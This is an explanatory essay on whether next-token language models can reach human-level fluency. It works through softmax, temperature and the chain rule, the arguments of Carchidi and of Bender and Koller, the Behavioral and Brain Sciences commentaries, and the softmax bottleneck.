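# Can Language Models Become Fully Fluent? What Limits Expression in Systems That Continue Text by Probability

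## How a language model produces text, and what full fluency would require

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to write. The model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end. This procedure is usually called autoregressive generation, and in it every token depends on all the tokens before it. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes it as the mainstream scheme in state-of-the-art models, although some alternatives do not work strictly from left to right.

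Some linguists, philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a language model can use language as flexibly as people do, especially for metaphors, analogies and new turns of phrase. Others reply that nothing in the way a model produces text prevents this. Both sides rely on facts about that process, several of which a reader can check with pencil and paper.

### Choosing one token

Before training, developers fix a vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens or more. A common method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. The model can still produce a word that nobody has written before by spelling it from these pieces, as long as its characters are in the starting set.

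At each position, the network turns the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector. The inner product of the two vectors is the token's logit, a raw score that is high when the token suits the context. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The vectors' limited length restricts which distributions a network can produce, but the basic behaviour of softmax does not depend on that.

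The system then uses a rule to choose a token from the distribution, a step engineers call sampling or decoding. The simplest rule is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "Time is a" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only four tokens can follow. The probabilities in the second column are invented.

| Continuation | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
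|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.665 | 0.395 |
| healer | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.239 | 0.306 |
| thief | 0.19 | 2.40 | 0.096 | 0.243 |
| landlord | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.0003 | 0.056 |

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is. It is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For "river" it is −log₂(0.50) = 1 bit, as surprising as a fair coin landing heads. For "landlord" it is −log₂(0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits, between the surprisal of six heads in a row and that of seven.

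Temperature is the number that every logit is divided by before softmax. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The square roots here are 0.707, 0.548, 0.436 and 0.100, and their sum is 1.791. "Landlord" therefore gets 0.100 / 1.791, or about 5.6%, up from 1%, while "river" drops from 50% to 39%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities instead, which reduces "landlord" to about 0.03%.

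*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024), a set of university course notes, shows that as the temperature rises without limit, all tokens approach equal probability, and as it falls towards zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring token. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so "landlord" stays last. In a real vocabulary, many other tokens would also rank near the bottom, most of them nonsense, and a higher temperature makes the nonsense more likely along with the good surprise.

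### From tokens to whole texts

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here the last token, xₙ, is the end symbol. The formula is the chain rule of probability, an identity that holds for any distribution over finite texts, so it does not imply a theory of language in which each word is a reaction to the words before it.

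Cotterell and colleagues give a short proof that any probability distribution over finite texts can be expressed through the probabilities of each next token and of stopping. They define the weight of an opening as the total probability of all texts that begin with it. The probability of a next token is then the weight of the opening with that token added, divided by the weight of the opening without it. The probability of stopping is the probability of exactly that text divided by its weight as an opening. When these probabilities are multiplied from the start of a text to its end, every weight cancels except that of the empty opening, which is 1 because every text begins with it. The product is therefore the probability of the text.

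The proof also applies to human writing. Suppose a table gave the probability of every finished letter a certain novelist might write on a certain morning, reflecting all her planning, crossing out and second thoughts. Those probabilities factorise in the same way. Drawing tokens from left to right with the correct next-token probabilities would therefore produce letters with exactly her distribution, even though she never composed a letter that way. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, treat this as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, and *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) states the same correspondence between distributions and next-token models. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one of the possible factorisations.

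The exact probability of each next token depends on a sum over every way the text could continue, and nobody can compute that sum for real language. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains, an autoregressive model uses learned estimates instead. So "it only predicts the next token" fairly describes the format of the output but is very little guide to its quality.

Every distribution over finite texts yields a set of next-token probabilities, but the reverse is not always true. Cotterell and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose first toss is fair. If it lands heads, every later toss is also heads. If it lands tails, each further step is either another tails or the end of the game, with equal chances. Every step has a proper probability distribution, but half of the total probability goes to an endless sequence of heads. This problem does not arise for softmax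 models whose context vectors stay within a fixed size, which covers most models in use, because the end symbol always keeps at least some fixed minimum probability and generation eventually ends.

That last point comes from a more general property of softmax. The number *e* raised to any finite power is positive, so a token could get probability zero only if its logit were minus infinity. Every token in the vocabulary therefore has a positive probability at every position. A text of finite length is a finite product of positive numbers, which is positive, and it follows that no finite string over the vocabulary is impossible for such a model. *Hamlet* has a positive probability, and so does the best metaphor of the next century. (Softmax is a choice, and other functions can output exact zeros. Many deployed systems also discard the least likely tokens before they draw, which brings the zeros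 back.)

This result is correct, but it doesn't show that a model is expressive. A machine that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 also gives every text a positive probability, at 16.6 bits of surprisal per token. The more important question is how much probability a model gives to apt but rare text. The probability of any one text is a poor guide to this, because even a dull paragraph of 200 tokens, with an average surprisal of 3 bits per token, has a probability of only 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The relevant comparison is between the total probability of all the texts that would serve the purpose well and the total probability of those that would not.

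### Base models and post-training

The probabilities come from training on text. At each position in a real document, the training program computes the surprisal of the token that came next, then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average surprisal. This average, called the cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the data. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

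Training rewards a base model for matching the frequencies of human writing, and doesn't favor the most common choice beyond its frequency. If writers in a certain kind of context choose "landlord" one time in a hundred, the ideal predictor gives it a probability of 1%. A lower probability would be an error, and so would a higher one, even if "landlord" is the best word available. A perfect base model would therefore make inventive choices as often as the people who wrote its training data.

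Language models have become much more fluent over time. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) compares how five generations of models continued the opening "The meaning of life is". A model built from *Moby Dick* that considered only the two preceding words continued with "gulped and gone". A recurrent network, the leading design of the mid-2010s, produced ungrammatical text. GPT-2's text was grammatical but did not quite make sense, and the replies of GPT-3 and GPT-4 could pass for a person's. A single sample from each model can only illustrate this progress. All five models produced text from next-token probabilities, so that format alone cannot explain why the early ones failed.

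Companies rarely offer a base model to the public. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers. They also collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. More recently, they have added tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

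An assistant still produces a next-token distribution at every step, and the identity and the positivity of softmax still hold, but its training target is no longer the frequency of human text. Even a base model, sampled at random, will often produce something other than the most typical continuation, so it is imprecise to say that a chatbot can only give the average of what it has read. For an assistant, this common complaint also leaves out a stage of training. If an assistant's prose is bland, the cause might be text prediction, raters' preferences or the sampling settings, and a reader can't tell which from the prose alone.

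### What full fluency would require

*Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Second Language Fluency* (Schmidt, 1991) reports that in 1979 the linguist Charles Fillmore distinguished four everyday meanings of "fluent". The first is being able to fill time with talk easily, as a sports announcer does. The second is speaking coherently and densely (Fillmore's example was Noam Chomsky). The third is always seeming to have something appropriate to say, whatever the setting. The fourth is excelling at puns, jokes and metaphors.

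For second-language learners, Schmidt prefers to define fluency more narrowly, as the ability to produce speech in real time without much effort. The Council of Europe's companion volume to its framework for describing language ability also separates a broad sense of fluency, being articulate, from a technical one, having ready access to what one knows. A language model is fluent in the technical sense by design, since it never has to search for a word. The dispute is about the broad sense, where a single overall verdict tends to mislead. Schmidt describes a study in which judges rated six Chinese learners of English. One learner resembled the fluent speakers in speed and amount of talk, but the judges rated her non-fluent because of her grammar.

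From here on, "full fluency" means human-level command of five abilities, which researchers can test separately.

Grammar includes a language's general rules and its odd exceptions. Mahowald and colleagues point out that English speakers say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the noun just before the verb is singular, and that they reject "a days" but accept "a beautiful five days in New York". A tester can check a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a correct and an incorrect version of a sentence.

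New expression means making words and sentence patterns that readers have not seen before but can still understand. English allows "Barack Obama-less-ness" but not "Barack Obama-ness-less". Neither is in a dictionary, so looking up existing words will not show which is acceptable.

Figurative language includes metaphor, idiom, irony and humour, and the analogies behind many metaphors. "Time is a landlord" and "Time is a cupboard" are both grammatical, but a metaphor works only if the reader can find something the two things share, such as rent that always falls due.

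Full fluency also requires a tone that suits the reader, the purpose and the point in the conversation. On the Council of Europe's scale for sociolinguistic appropriateness, advanced speakers can adjust their formality to the setting, keep it consistent, and express strong disagreement diplomatically.

Unlike the other requirements, variety cannot be shown in a single short text. A writer who uses the same superb metaphor in every essay lacks variety, but someone who reads only one of the essays would not know. It is probably fairer to compare a model with many writers than with one, because millions of people send requests to the same model, whereas much of the variety in human writing comes from many different people writing.

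People can have one of these abilities without another. At the upper-intermediate level of the Council of Europe's scale for precision, a learner can convey the essential points even in demanding situations, though their language still "lacks expressive power and idiomaticity". There is no reason to expect a model's scores on these abilities to rise and fall together either.

### Cannot, rarely, and without understanding

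Critics of language models make three claims that are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that a model cannot produce a certain text, that it rarely does, and that it produces the text without understanding it.

Before truncation, a language model with an ordinary softmax output gives every finite text a nonzero probability, so the claim that it cannot produce certain texts is literally false. This does not refute the more careful claim that the model cannot give good texts the right probability in every context. "Expressiveness" can mean the range of texts a model can produce or the range of distributions over texts it can represent, and softmax guarantees only the range of texts. The chain rule guarantees that correct next-token probabilities exist, but not that a network of a given size can represent them or that training will find them. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that the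 chain-rule argument concerns what an autoregressive system can express, and leaves open whether the system can learn it by next-token prediction. To show that it cannot, a critic needs a proof or a constructed task on which the method demonstrably fails.

Finding out whether a model rarely produces apt text requires counting across many samples, because one bad poem or one brilliant line cannot settle it. The result depends on the prompt, the temperature and the post-training, so a claim that "models" seldom write a good metaphor is incomplete unless it specifies them. Repeated sampling makes rarity less of an obstacle. If "landlord" has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, a hundred independent draws have a 63% chance of including it at least once. Someone or something must then recognise it among the draws of "river" and "thief", which shifts part of the difficulty from producing apt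 text to judging it.

The claim about understanding is different because it concerns the writer rather than the text. Two writers could produce the same letter, word for word, when only one of them understood it. Mahowald and colleagues warn against inferring good thought from good language, or bad language from bad thought. They distinguish formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, the use of language to get things done in the world. In humans, the two depend on different brain systems. For example, people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, may still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. *Large Language Models* (2023) compares this distinction to the one that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller draw between linguistic form and the meaning outside it.

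Full fluency is a standard for texts, so a lack of understanding counts against it only when it shows in the text, as when a metaphor stops making sense in the next sentence or a condolence letter opens with a joke. One can consistently hold that a model is fully fluent and understands nothing. Better prose will not change the mind of someone who holds that view, though it should persuade someone who denies that models can write well.

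## The argument that continuing text cannot match human language use

People who hold that a language model can never match human language use usually rely on one of two arguments. The first, which goes back to René Descartes, starts from the freedom with which people speak. The second is that text contains only the forms of words, so a system that learns only from text never learns their meanings.

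### The creative aspect of language use

In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes proposed a way to tell a person from a machine in human shape. He thought a machine might utter words, even particular words when something acted on its body, but could never arrange them in enough different ways to reply fittingly to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human can. In 1668, his follower Géraud de Cordemoy added that a speaker also shows signs of a mind by giving the listener ideas that are new to him but related to what he was thinking about.

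The linguist Noam Chomsky took up these observations in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), calling them "the creative aspect of language use". "Creative" here applies to ordinary conversation as well as poetry. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) breaks this creativity into three features. Human speech is unbounded, because a speaker can form any number of new meaningful sentences. It is also free of control by stimuli, in that circumstances may prompt a remark but no fixed rule links situations or bodily states to utterances. Finally, it is appropriate, meaning that it suits the circumstances in a way that listeners recognise, often because they might have said something similar. Speech counts as creative only when it has all three features. A random word generator has the first two, but its output isn't appropriate to the circumstances. When a talking thermostat announces "It is cold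 in here", the remark is appropriate, but the temperature controls it.

The idea of freedom from stimuli owes much to Chomsky's 1959 review of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who treated utterances as responses to stimuli. Someone who sees a red chair may say "red" or "chair". A behaviourist can attribute "red" to the colour and "chair" to the shape, but only after hearing which word the person chose. Chomsky objected that a stimulus that can be identified only after the response is no longer part of the outside world and can't be used to predict what someone will say.

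Carchidi's case against language models comes down to five steps:

1. Human language use is unbounded, free of control by stimuli and appropriate, all at once.
2. A system matches human language use only if its own use of language has all three properties.
3. A language model's input and programming control its output.
4. Its output is appropriate only in the sense of serving a goal that developers chose, whereas a speaker's words are appropriate as the expression of a thought.
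5. Therefore a language model does not match human language use.

To support the claim about control, Carchidi points out that a model always produces a likely continuation of any input it is given, and never stays silent, changes its procedure or starts a conversation of its own accord. He thinks random sampling makes no difference, because a program that sometimes picks the second or third most likely token is still following its instructions. He concedes that models are unbounded in a weak sense, since they produce new combinations of words without limit, but he doubts that they use these combinations as an instrument of thought and self-expression.

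Carchidi gives weaker support for his claim about appropriateness. He argues that developers would not need to post-train a base model if it could already use language appropriately. But when a base model answers a question with more questions, its output is an appropriate continuation of a web page, because nothing in the text showed that somebody wanted an answer. Having been corrected to win other people's approval cannot disqualify a speaker either, because parents, teachers and editors correct humans in the same way.

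Carchidi also denies that language models explain creative language use. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and others showed how a finite device can generate infinitely many expressions. Chomsky and his followers used this result to divide the problem. They study the mental system that makes free speech possible and leave aside why a person says one thing rather than another. They regard that choice as neither determined nor random, and perhaps beyond human science. Carchidi objects that researchers who present language models as theories of language ignore the difficulty that led to this division.

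He leaves open whether a machine could ever speak freely, but thinks it would need a design radically different from the Transformer, the type of network behind most current models. He also reports the linguist Mark Baker's suspicion that judging what is appropriate cannot be done by computation at all. Baker published that in 2007, when no program could hold a conversation on an arbitrary subject.

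### Whether freedom from stimuli could show in a text

The claim that a model's input controls its output is about what causes the words. If a device wrote letters with exactly the same probabilities as a novelist, no reader could tell which of the two was free from control by stimuli, however many letters they read. If that freedom is purely a fact about causes, a text written without it can be just as good.

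A text can still give evidence against freedom. If a model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, or reversed its opinion whenever a user reworded the question, readers could reasonably suspect a fixed link between stimulus and response. Chomsky's original criterion was the absence of such a link, which an observer can check. A model that samples at an ordinary temperature passes this check in a weak sense, since one prompt yields many different texts. Carchidi answers that random choice is not freedom, which is surely right, but this replaces a criterion about behaviour with one about inner workings.

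The argument also brings back the problem that Chomsky found in Skinner. Carchidi describes language models as controlled by a combination of external stimuli and internal ones, including their programming. If instructions inside a system count as stimuli, it is hard to see what would not. A developer could run a model in a loop where it reads only its own earlier output and chooses at intervals whether to send someone a message. The messages would have no outside prompt, but a critic could call the loop the stimulus, much as Skinner could always find a stimulus for someone saying "chair".

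The same difficulty affects the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Carchidi is willing to grant that GPT-4 and similar systems pass it. He objects that the machine has no choice but to take part, so it is under control throughout. He admits that this makes it "nearly self-defeating" to look for creative language use in a system that people must prompt. But the human in a Turing test also answers because someone asked, and nobody concludes from this that her speech is not free.

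Carchidi quotes the philosopher John Collins, who says that in creative speech it is as if the speaker had "harnessed randomness" in a meaningful way. To an observer, such speech varies unpredictably but still fits the context. Researchers can measure both the variation and the fit, and Descartes originally demanded both in replies.

### From form to meaning

The best-known version of the second argument is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander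 describes a home-made coconut catapult, a vague compliment is enough. But when a bear attacks and the islander begs for advice on making a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, such as objects or a speaker's intentions.
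2. Text contains the forms without the objects or the intentions.
3. No learner can recover the relation from the forms alone.
4. Some situations call for words that only someone who grasps the relation would find.
5. Therefore a system that learns only from text will fail in some of those situations.

Unlike Carchidi's argument, this one predicts failures that a reader could see, because of its fourth premise. Without that premise, the conclusion would be only that the system does not understand.

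In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They argued that readers supply any coherence in its output. In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun attributed the models' limits to language itself. They argued that much of what people know is non-verbal, such as how to handle tools or find their way around a room, and that speakers leave it out because listeners already know it. In their view, a system that learns only from language will therefore have a shallow understanding, however good it becomes at conversation. This objection would apply to any method of learning from text alone, not only next-token prediction.

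In their survey *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cite a 2022 poll that asked 480 researchers in natural language processing whether a generative model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. 51% agreed that it could. Mitchell and Krakauer also warn that a model can score well by relying on clues in a test. An earlier language model came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments, but other researchers noticed that words such as "not" often indicated the correct answer. When they removed those clues, the model did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that large models may have a kind of understanding that differs from human understanding and that tests designed for humans are poorly suited to detect.

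The octopus story has held up poorly as a prediction. Bender and Koller gave the islander's plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. A reader who types it into a current assistant will get workable advice. A defender can correctly answer that the web is full of text about bears and sticks, so the assistant has encountered far more relevant language than the octopus did. But this implies that the octopus failed because it had heard too little, whereas the original claim was that exposure to linguistic form alone could never be enough. To defend that claim, a critic has to find requests that people handle easily but that nothing in the training text prepares a model for.

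### The debate in Behavioral and Brain Sciences

Futrell and Mahowald's long article *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026 with 25 commentaries. They hold that language models have learned a substantial part of linguistic structure, but concede that nothing, including the models, is yet a complete theory of language. They reject both the view that the models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that the models have made linguistic theory obsolete.

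Futrell and Mahowald argue in part from earlier predictions of failure that turned out wrong. In 1957, Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had presumably never occurred in English, and inferred that any statistical model would rule both out on the same grounds. The inference holds for a model that only counts whole strings, but not for one that generalises from them. As late as 2015, prominent linguists maintained that purely statistical methods could not separate certain grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald cite controlled tests in which models draw many such distinctions. This record does not prove that new predictions of failure will also be wrong, but it is a good reason to ask that they rest on more than an appeal to how the models work.

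They also argue that when a hard task imposes many constraints at once, few solutions will satisfy them all, so two systems that succeed at it probably solve it in partly similar ways. For example, a network trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the brain's visual system. Whether this carries over to language depends on whether people and models are solving the same problem, which many of the commentators dispute.

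Lupyan, a psychologist, thinks competent use is enough to settle whether models can match human speakers. Some critics objected that ChatGPT could not draw a correct syntax tree for a difficult sentence. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't either, yet is a highly competent speaker. In an informal experiment, he asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. One of the sentences was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Readers found the two sets about equally meaningless and could not reliably tell which sentences came from the model. That is a narrow test, because nonsense doesn't have to suit a reader or serve a purpose. Lupyan himself says the point of language is to do things with it, such as winning cooperation or working out what someone else is thinking.

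The commentary most directly opposed to Carchidi is *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect* (July 2026). It calls language models "the first viable scientific models" of creative language use because they produce fluent language that suits the situation and also supply concrete hypotheses about the mechanism. Chomsky thought creative use was the part of language that science might never explain.

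The philosopher Millière describes how researchers can test a hypothesis about a model's mechanism. They run the model on two matching sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, then copy a selected part of the network's internal activity from the plural run into the singular run. If the predicted verb changes from "is" to "are" across many such pairs, that part of the activity evidently encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. Nobody can perform this experiment on a human brain. However, subject-verb agreement follows a rule, whereas a mechanistic account of creative language use would have to explain the choice of one remark among many grammatical ones. Carchidi would say that even a complete account of that kind left out the freedom of that choice.

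Many sceptics concede that language models produce humanlike text. Capone and Lenci write that the models' strings "closely approximate the ones produced by humans", but they think the models lack the mapping between forms and meanings that linguistics exists to explain. Engineers, by contrast, could learn about flight from aeroplanes because aeroplanes do fly. Murphy and colleagues attribute the models' success to large networks being able to approximate almost any function. They cite a model that accepted "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as a grammatical sentence, and ask what such a system can have learned. Critics of this kind compare neural networks to epicycles, the circles moving on circles that let Ptolemy fit the path of any planet while keeping the Earth at the centre. Such a fit doesn't explain why the planets move. But a model that fits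 good letters can still be used to write one, just as epicycles can be used to predict where Mars will be tonight.

Bolhuis and colleagues make the most categorical case in their commentary. They regard language models as probabilistic analyses of flat strings of words, an approach that goes back to Andrey Markov's 1913 study of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The human mind, by contrast, builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning, and children do this with very little input. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that a language model may sound like a human language user but can never be one in its probabilistic form. Their evidence includes experiments with "impossible" languages, which have rules that no human language follows, such as rules that depend on counting words. Human brains respond differently to these rules than to the rules of human languages, but Bolhuis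 and colleagues argue that a language model learns both kinds of language equally well.

Bowers and Mitchell review the experiments on this point and find that models often learn impossible languages about as easily as real ones. Models most clearly failed to learn languages whose words were in random order, or in a different scrambled order for each sentence length, which would be hard for any learner. Kallini and Potts read the evidence more favourably, and propose using both the matches and the mismatches with human learning to build better models. If Bowers and Mitchell are right, language models are poor models of how children learn language, but being able to learn impossible languages does not make their English worse.

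Heinz and Rawski accuse Futrell and Mahowald of caricaturing their opponents to look moderate. They also complain that language models have revealed almost no new linguistic phenomena, which is another objection to the models as science.

McDermott-Hinman and Feiman argue that language models only reproduce the statistics of their training text, and would have to violate those statistics to add grammar to a language as deaf children at a school in Nicaragua did. The children created a sign language from scratch, and each new group of pupils added grammar that was missing from the signing they had learned from. The second group, for instance, began to use positions in space to show that several signs concerned the same person or thing. This is a real difference between children and a system that aims to match its data. But to be fully fluent, a model only needs to produce new words and sentences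 within an existing language, which is part of matching the statistics of human text.

### The missing premise

In everyday discussion, people often argue that a language model cannot write as humans do because it only outputs next-token probabilities. This does not follow, because by the chain rule, human writing has next-token probabilities too. The argument needs a further premise about what real models lack, and five are often proposed.

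| Added premise | What it might rule out | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The output layer can represent only some distributions | Giving the right probabilities to all the good continuations at once | Mathematics, then measurements of whether real contexts need the missing distributions |
| The network does limited computation for each token | Choices that need a long calculation first | Proofs about idealised networks, then tests on real writing tasks |
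| The training text is finite | Correct use of rare patterns | Proofs about learning, then tests on material absent from the training text |
| The training goal is prediction rather than communication | Text that serves a reader's needs | Experiments that change the goal |
| The model has no contact with the world | Text that depends on what writers leave unsaid | Comparisons with models that also learn from images or action |

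All five are at least partly empirical. A theorem may show that a network of a certain size cannot represent some distribution, but only evidence can show that good writing ever requires it. Computation is limited in the usual design because every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the choice is. A model can partly get around this by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Limited data cannot be the full explanation, since people learn from much less. Ármannsson and colleagues found that the best models of 2024 often got a pattern of Icelandic gender agreement wrong. They estimate that children master it after hearing at most about twenty million words, presumably a fraction of the Icelandic in the models' training data.

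Experiments on how languages change support the premise about communication. Culbertson, Kirby and Smith describe studies in which volunteers learn a miniature language and pass it on to the next volunteer. If the volunteers only learn and reproduce the language, it shrinks into something easy to remember but useless for conveying anything. It develops structure like that of real languages when they must also use it to communicate. The researchers suggest that language models may write like humans because they learn from people who had something to communicate. If so, text contains enough traces of human purposes for a model to learn from, which supports the models' defenders. The same explanation suggests that these traces could fade when models learn from other models' output, and the commentary cites evidence that such text degenerates, with too many probable sentences and some meaningless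 ones.

Bunzeck and colleagues point out that Finnish and Polish children hear verb forms for "you" very often, yet produce the forms for "I" earlier and more accurately. A computational model that learned from the same kind of input followed frequency and produced the "you" forms first. The obvious explanation is that the children wanted to talk about themselves. The premise that models follow frequency fits base models better than assistants, whose post-training rewards more than matching frequencies. But changing the training goal is not an easy fix. Bunzeck and colleagues report that most experiments that rewarded small models for successful communication made their language worse by standard measures.

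Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reports a comparison between artificial agents that learned to follow verbal instructions. Some learned by acting in a three-dimensional environment, and others learned the same tasks from flat images of it. The agents that could act were much better at handling new combinations of words, so richer experience can improve language, as Browning and LeCun would expect. But both groups had some contact with a world beyond text. Lampinen notes that many current language models do too, because they learn partly from images, though still mostly from text. Critics can therefore argue only that these models have too little contact with the world, and they need to show which kinds of writing suffer as a result.

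## Which word probabilities the output layer can represent

A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of that token's vector and a context vector, which represents the text so far. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) points out that the token vectors stay the same in every context. As a result, the model cannot represent some next-token distributions, however large the rest of the network is. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. Critics of language models can cite the theorem behind it, but the theorem rules out less than it seems to.

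### Why short vectors restrict the probabilities

Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary and each token's vector is a single number: 1 for "river", 0 for "healer" and −1 for "thief". If the context vector is the number h, the logits are h, 0 and −h. The logit for "healer" is always between the other two, so no context can make "healer" the single most likely token. The model also can't make "river" and "thief" both likely and "healer" unlikely. The logits for "river" and "thief" add up to twice the logit for "healer", and softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, so the probability of "river" times that of "thief" always equals the square of the probability of "healer". A distribution of 45%, 10% and 45% breaks this rule, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20 and 0.10 × 0.10 is 0.01.

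A second number in each vector solves the problem. Let "river" be (1, 0), "healer" (0, 1) and "thief" (−1, 0). The context vector (0, −1.5) then gives logits of 0, −1.5 and 0, which softmax turns into 45%, 10% and 45%. In general, a model with a vocabulary of V tokens needs vectors of V − 1 numbers to represent every distribution. Real models use far shorter vectors. A model might use vectors of 4,096 numbers for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

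The logits for many contexts form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. In the model with single numbers, every row is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the rank is 1. If the vectors have D numbers, each row is a sum of D fixed rows, each scaled by one number from the context vector. The rank therefore cannot exceed D, even if the table has billions of rows.

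In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) compared this table with an ideal one that holds the logarithm of the true probability of every token in every context. They proved that if D is smaller than the rank of the ideal table minus one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. The one is subtracted because adding the same constant to all the logits in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged, which gives the model an extra dimension. A better network behind the output layer can't prevent the error, because its context vectors would still have only D entries.

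The theorem rules out a perfect match in all contexts at once. It doesn't establish how many contexts have errors or how large the errors are, so an error in the ninth decimal place of one rare token's probability would be enough to satisfy it. Every text also still has a positive probability.

The theorem matters in practice only if the ideal table has a high rank. Yang and colleagues could only hypothesize that it does, because nobody knows the true probabilities. They pointed out that a small change in context can greatly change which word is likely to come next. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics, but rarely does in a textbook on American domestic history. They also argued that if the rank were low, people could make every meaning by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic ingredients, and they knew of no such set in linguistics or cognitive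 science. At the time, context vectors usually had a few hundred numbers, while vocabularies could reach 100,000 tokens.

Their remedy, the mixture of softmaxes, computes several context vectors for the same text, turns each into a full distribution, and takes a weighted average of the distributions. Averaging the vectors before softmax would not help, because the average of several vectors is just another vector of the same length. Averaging the probabilities afterwards removes the limit on rank. On a standard collection of news text, this lowered the perplexity of a strong model of the time from 51.1 to 47.7 with slightly fewer parameters. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it faced 50 equally likely tokens.)

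That improvement does not prove that rank was the cause, since a mixture also changes other things about a model. *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* disputes that models with higher-rank tables predict better. Because of this dispute, Chang and McCallum, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, looked for a different explanation of why mixtures work.

### When the wrong words lie between the right ones

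The explanation they found resembles the problem with "healer". In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (2022), Chang and McCallum start from a well-known regularity in word vectors. Contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, so in training, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" becomes roughly equal to the difference between those for "woman" and "man". The four vectors form a parallelogram, and rearranging gives:

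woman + king = man + queen

Taking the inner product of both sides with any context vector gives the same equation for the logits. Suppose "woman" and "king" both have a logit of 5. The logits of "man" and "queen" must then add to 10, so they cannot both be below 5. If "man" has a logit of 3, "queen" has a logit of 7 and is more probable than both intended words.

The probability of "woman" times that of "king" equals the probability of "man" times that of "queen". Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so if "woman" and "king" are equally likely, "man" and "queen" together must be at least as likely as "woman" and "king" together. The intended words, "woman" and "king", can then each have a probability of at most 25%. Longer vectors do not help as long as the equation holds, but in Yang and colleagues' theorem the problem disappears once D is large enough.

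Chang and McCallum give the example of a sentence about a jester who cannot decide whether to bow first to a woman or a king. The sentence breaks off at "the jester decided on the", so the next word should be "woman", "king" or a synonym of either. In their illustration, GPT-2 gives "king" 70%, "queen" 15%, "woman" 5% and "man" 2%. Random sampling would therefore choose "queen" or "man", neither of which fits the sentence, about one time in six.

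They also prove a general version. If some of the token vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others, then under a mild condition on the vectors' directions, there are sets of words that the model cannot rank above the rest. Four vectors in a plane are always dependent in this way, and so are three on a line.

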